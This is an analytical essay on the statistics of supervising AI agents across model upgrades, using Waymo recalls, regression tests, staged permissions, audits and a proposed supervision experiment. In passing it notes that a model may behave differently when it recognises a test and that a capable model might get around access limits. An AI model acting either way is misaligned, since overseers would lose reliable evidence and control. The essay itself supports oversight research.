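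Systems that perform well on average have still failed in particular cases. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that regulators estimated that all 3,791 recalled vehicles had the defect. Cars that run the same program can all share a weakness, whereas human drivers' weaknesses vary. Many copies of an agent running on the same model have this problem too.

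Waymo's cars also drove into closed construction zones on freeways. The company took them off freeways in May, and a recall followed after at least 13 incidents (Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, 2026). In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of such incidents, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Nobody could have foreseen this problem from the 68% figure, because Teoh and colleagues studied a period when the driverless cars didn't use freeways. The regulator withdrew permission only for the roads where the problem occurred. An employer could likewise withdraw permission only for refunds if an agent handles those badly and everything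 else well.

Waiting for better evidence also has drawbacks. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a scenario in which cars only 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale, keep improving, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives by 2070. The argument against waiting is weaker for most agents. While the shop gathers evidence, its agent still fixes bugs under review, so the delay takes up the reviewer's time and slows the work somewhat. The argument is stronger where a shortage of reviewers leaves useful work undone.

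A car crash is usually obvious, but an AI agent's wrong tax calculation may go unnoticed for months. Driving also changes little from year to year, whereas an agent's job expands with each new model. American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate its crash rate. They can't calculate a similar rate from OpenAI's reports of misaligned behaviour, which describe cases without giving the number of tasks they came from.

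One large advantage of agents is that a company can safely replay their work with simulated tools, as OpenAI did with its staff's coding tasks. If the shop had 3,000 old changes with known correct results, it could test a new model on all of them within days instead of waiting 60 days for new ones.

### What carries over to a new model

A regression test replays old work on a new version to see whether anything has got worse. It can reveal problems even when the average has improved. Suppose the shop has 1,000 old fixes on file. The old model gets 980 right, and all 20 of its errors involve time zones, so the reviewer checks only the time-zone fixes. She catches 15 of the errors and misses five. The new model gets 990 right, but only two of its ten errors involve time zones. The other eight involve refunds, which nobody checks. If she catches the same share of time-zone errors as before,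 about 8.5 errors now get through instead of five, and the damage rises from $50,000 to $85,000, although the error rate has halved.

One run of each model is not enough to find such changes. If both models succeed 80% of the time on a task, there is a 16% chance that the old one passes and the new one fails through luck alone. Running the old model twice and comparing the results shows how many apparent regressions come from luck. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability with repeated runs, reworded instructions and simulated tool faults. These methods would also expose tasks that the new model passes only under ideal conditions.

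If the new model gets 300 representative old fixes right, the shop can apply the 3/*n* formula to it as it did to the old model. The result covers only tasks like those, not the bigger jobs that people will give a better model. It is also weak evidence of whether the agent stays within its authority, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. The shop should keep its test fixes private, since a developer could otherwise train the next model on them.

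The old model's record is much harder to carry over. Littlewood and Strigini found that a company's past successes support trust in its next product only if the products are very similar, and that no convincing measure of similarity existed for software. Engineers who need very high reliability try to change as little as possible from one trusted design to the next, but replacing an agent's model may change its behaviour on every task at once.

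Even if each upgrade were equally likely to preserve the old standard, a short run of successes would prove little. With no other information, the chance that the next product succeeds after *n* successes out of *n* is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After five good upgrades, the chance that the sixth is also good is 6/7, or 86%. Reaching 99% takes 98 good upgrades in a row, or about 13 years at one every seven weeks. Littlewood and Strigini think this calculation is probably optimistic, because successive products differ.

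Small updates need testing too. Waymo changed its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026 regulators asked whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations they were examining happened after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that running the program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix.

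The shop can keep its test set, its correct answers and its estimates of how much damage an error does. Limits on what the agent can access also carry over, as long as a more capable model can't get around them. The reviewer's detection rate may not carry over, because it depends on the kind of mistake the model makes.

### Widening permission in stages

The shop can reduce human review in stages. GitLab, which sells software development tools, recommends three. The agent first suggests actions for a person to carry out, then acts with a person's approval, and finally acts alone within set limits while people handle exceptions. Before each step up, the shop should set the success rate the agent must reach and the number of results it must be measured over. This is a vendor's advice, not evidence that the method works, but it fits the statistics well.

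Limiting the damage from errors lets the agent start working alone much sooner. Suppose the shop releases each unreviewed tax fix to only a tenth of its customers for the first week, which cuts the damage an error does from $10,000 to $1,000. The shop can then tolerate an error rate of 10%, and 29 clean results are enough to show that the agent meets it. The limited releases add to this evidence if somebody later checks whether the fixes were right. Once the total reaches 300 clean results, the shop can release fixes to everyone at once.

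The count means nothing if the reviewer approves fixes without reading them. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so a company that treated approval as success might give almost any agent more autonomy. GitLab argues that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none because it creates false confidence.

GitLab also suggests that once an agent has passed the threshold, a company should regularly ask why its autonomy hasn't widened. That question could push the company only toward more autonomy, and the freeway ban shows why it must also be able to reduce it. Suppose the shop audits one unreviewed fix in ten at random, and the auditor never misses an error. If the agent gets worse unnoticed, it will release an average of nine other wrong fixes before the audit finds one. Those nine would do $90,000 of damage if released to all customers at once, or $9,000 if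 each fix still goes to a tenth of customers first.

The shop knows about a model upgrade in advance, so it doesn't need to wait for the audit. It can replay the old fixes with the new model, return the agent to the approval stage and have it qualify for each step again. For tax fixes, this requires at most a few hundred reviews per upgrade.

### A test of supervision across generations

A shop that gave an agent permission in stages would learn whether that agent was ready to work unsupervised there. Finding out whether each new generation of models takes more or less skill to supervise requires an experiment that compares models, supervisors and amounts of supervision.

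Such an experiment needs two sets of tasks. A fixed set stays the same for every model, so that changes in the results come from the model. A growing set adds tasks that people have recently started to delegate, so that the experiment also covers the work they give to new models. The researchers randomly assign each task to no supervision, light supervision (five minutes with the finished result) or full supervision (as much time as the reviewer wants, with the agent's log and the means to run tests).

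The supervisors' skills should vary in both kind and level. For tax software, some would know tax, some programming, some both and some neither. The researchers record how many minutes each review takes and how much damage the uncaught errors would have done. They can do all of this on a copy of the shop's systems, so leaving an agent unsupervised harms nobody.

Published studies already contain many of the parts:

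| Part of the test | Where it exists |
|---|---|
| The same tasks for successive models | METR's task suite; OpenAI's replay of coding tasks |
| New, harder tasks as models improve | METR's update of November 2026 |
| Repeated runs and deliberate disturbances | Rabanser and colleagues |
| Hidden errors, reviewers of different skill, time spent | Dissanayake and colleagues' programming experiment |
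| Random assignment of people to stronger and weaker models | Merali's experiments |
| Random assignment of the amount of supervision, with damage recorded for each model | A proposal |

None of the studies in the table combines these parts, and doing so would be expensive. Researchers need about 95 errors in each group to reliably distinguish a 60% detection rate from a 40% one. If a fifth of the results contain an error, each group needs 475 reviews. Four kinds of supervisor, two amounts of supervision, two models and two task sets make 32 groups, or 15,200 reviews. At ten minutes each and $150 an hour, the reviews would cost about $380,000. A large AI company could afford this, and 64 reviewers working full-time could finish in about a week. More reviewers might be needed if people with similar knowledge differ a lot in how well they review.

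Current agents may not make enough mistakes on ordinary tasks for a fifth of the results to contain errors, so the researchers would have to add errors from earlier runs. But reviewers who see errors that often will probably stay more alert than they would at work. A smaller group should therefore review results with a realistic error rate, to measure how much the main figures overstate detection.

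The results would distinguish between the main possibilities as follows, with each row comparing who can keep the average loss below the limit in the same review time:

| Change in skill demand | With the old model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Falling | Only people who know both tax and programming | Anyone who knows either |
| Rising | Anyone who knows either | Only people who know both |
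| Changing in kind | Anyone who knows programming | Anyone who knows tax |
| Supervisor no longer needed | People with some relevant knowledge | The agent, with no supervision |
| Beyond any of these supervisors | People who know both | Nobody |

The researchers should apply the table to each task set separately, because an average over both could show no change if skill demand fell on the fixed tasks and rose on the growing set.

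They should also report the detection rate alongside the loss, because a model that makes fewer errors can lower the loss even if reviewers catch a smaller share of them.

Reviewers also improve with practice, so if they checked the old model's work in spring and the new model's in autumn, better results could come from the reviewers' extra six months of experience. In each round, reviewers should therefore check work from both the previous model and the new one, in random order and without knowing which model produced it.
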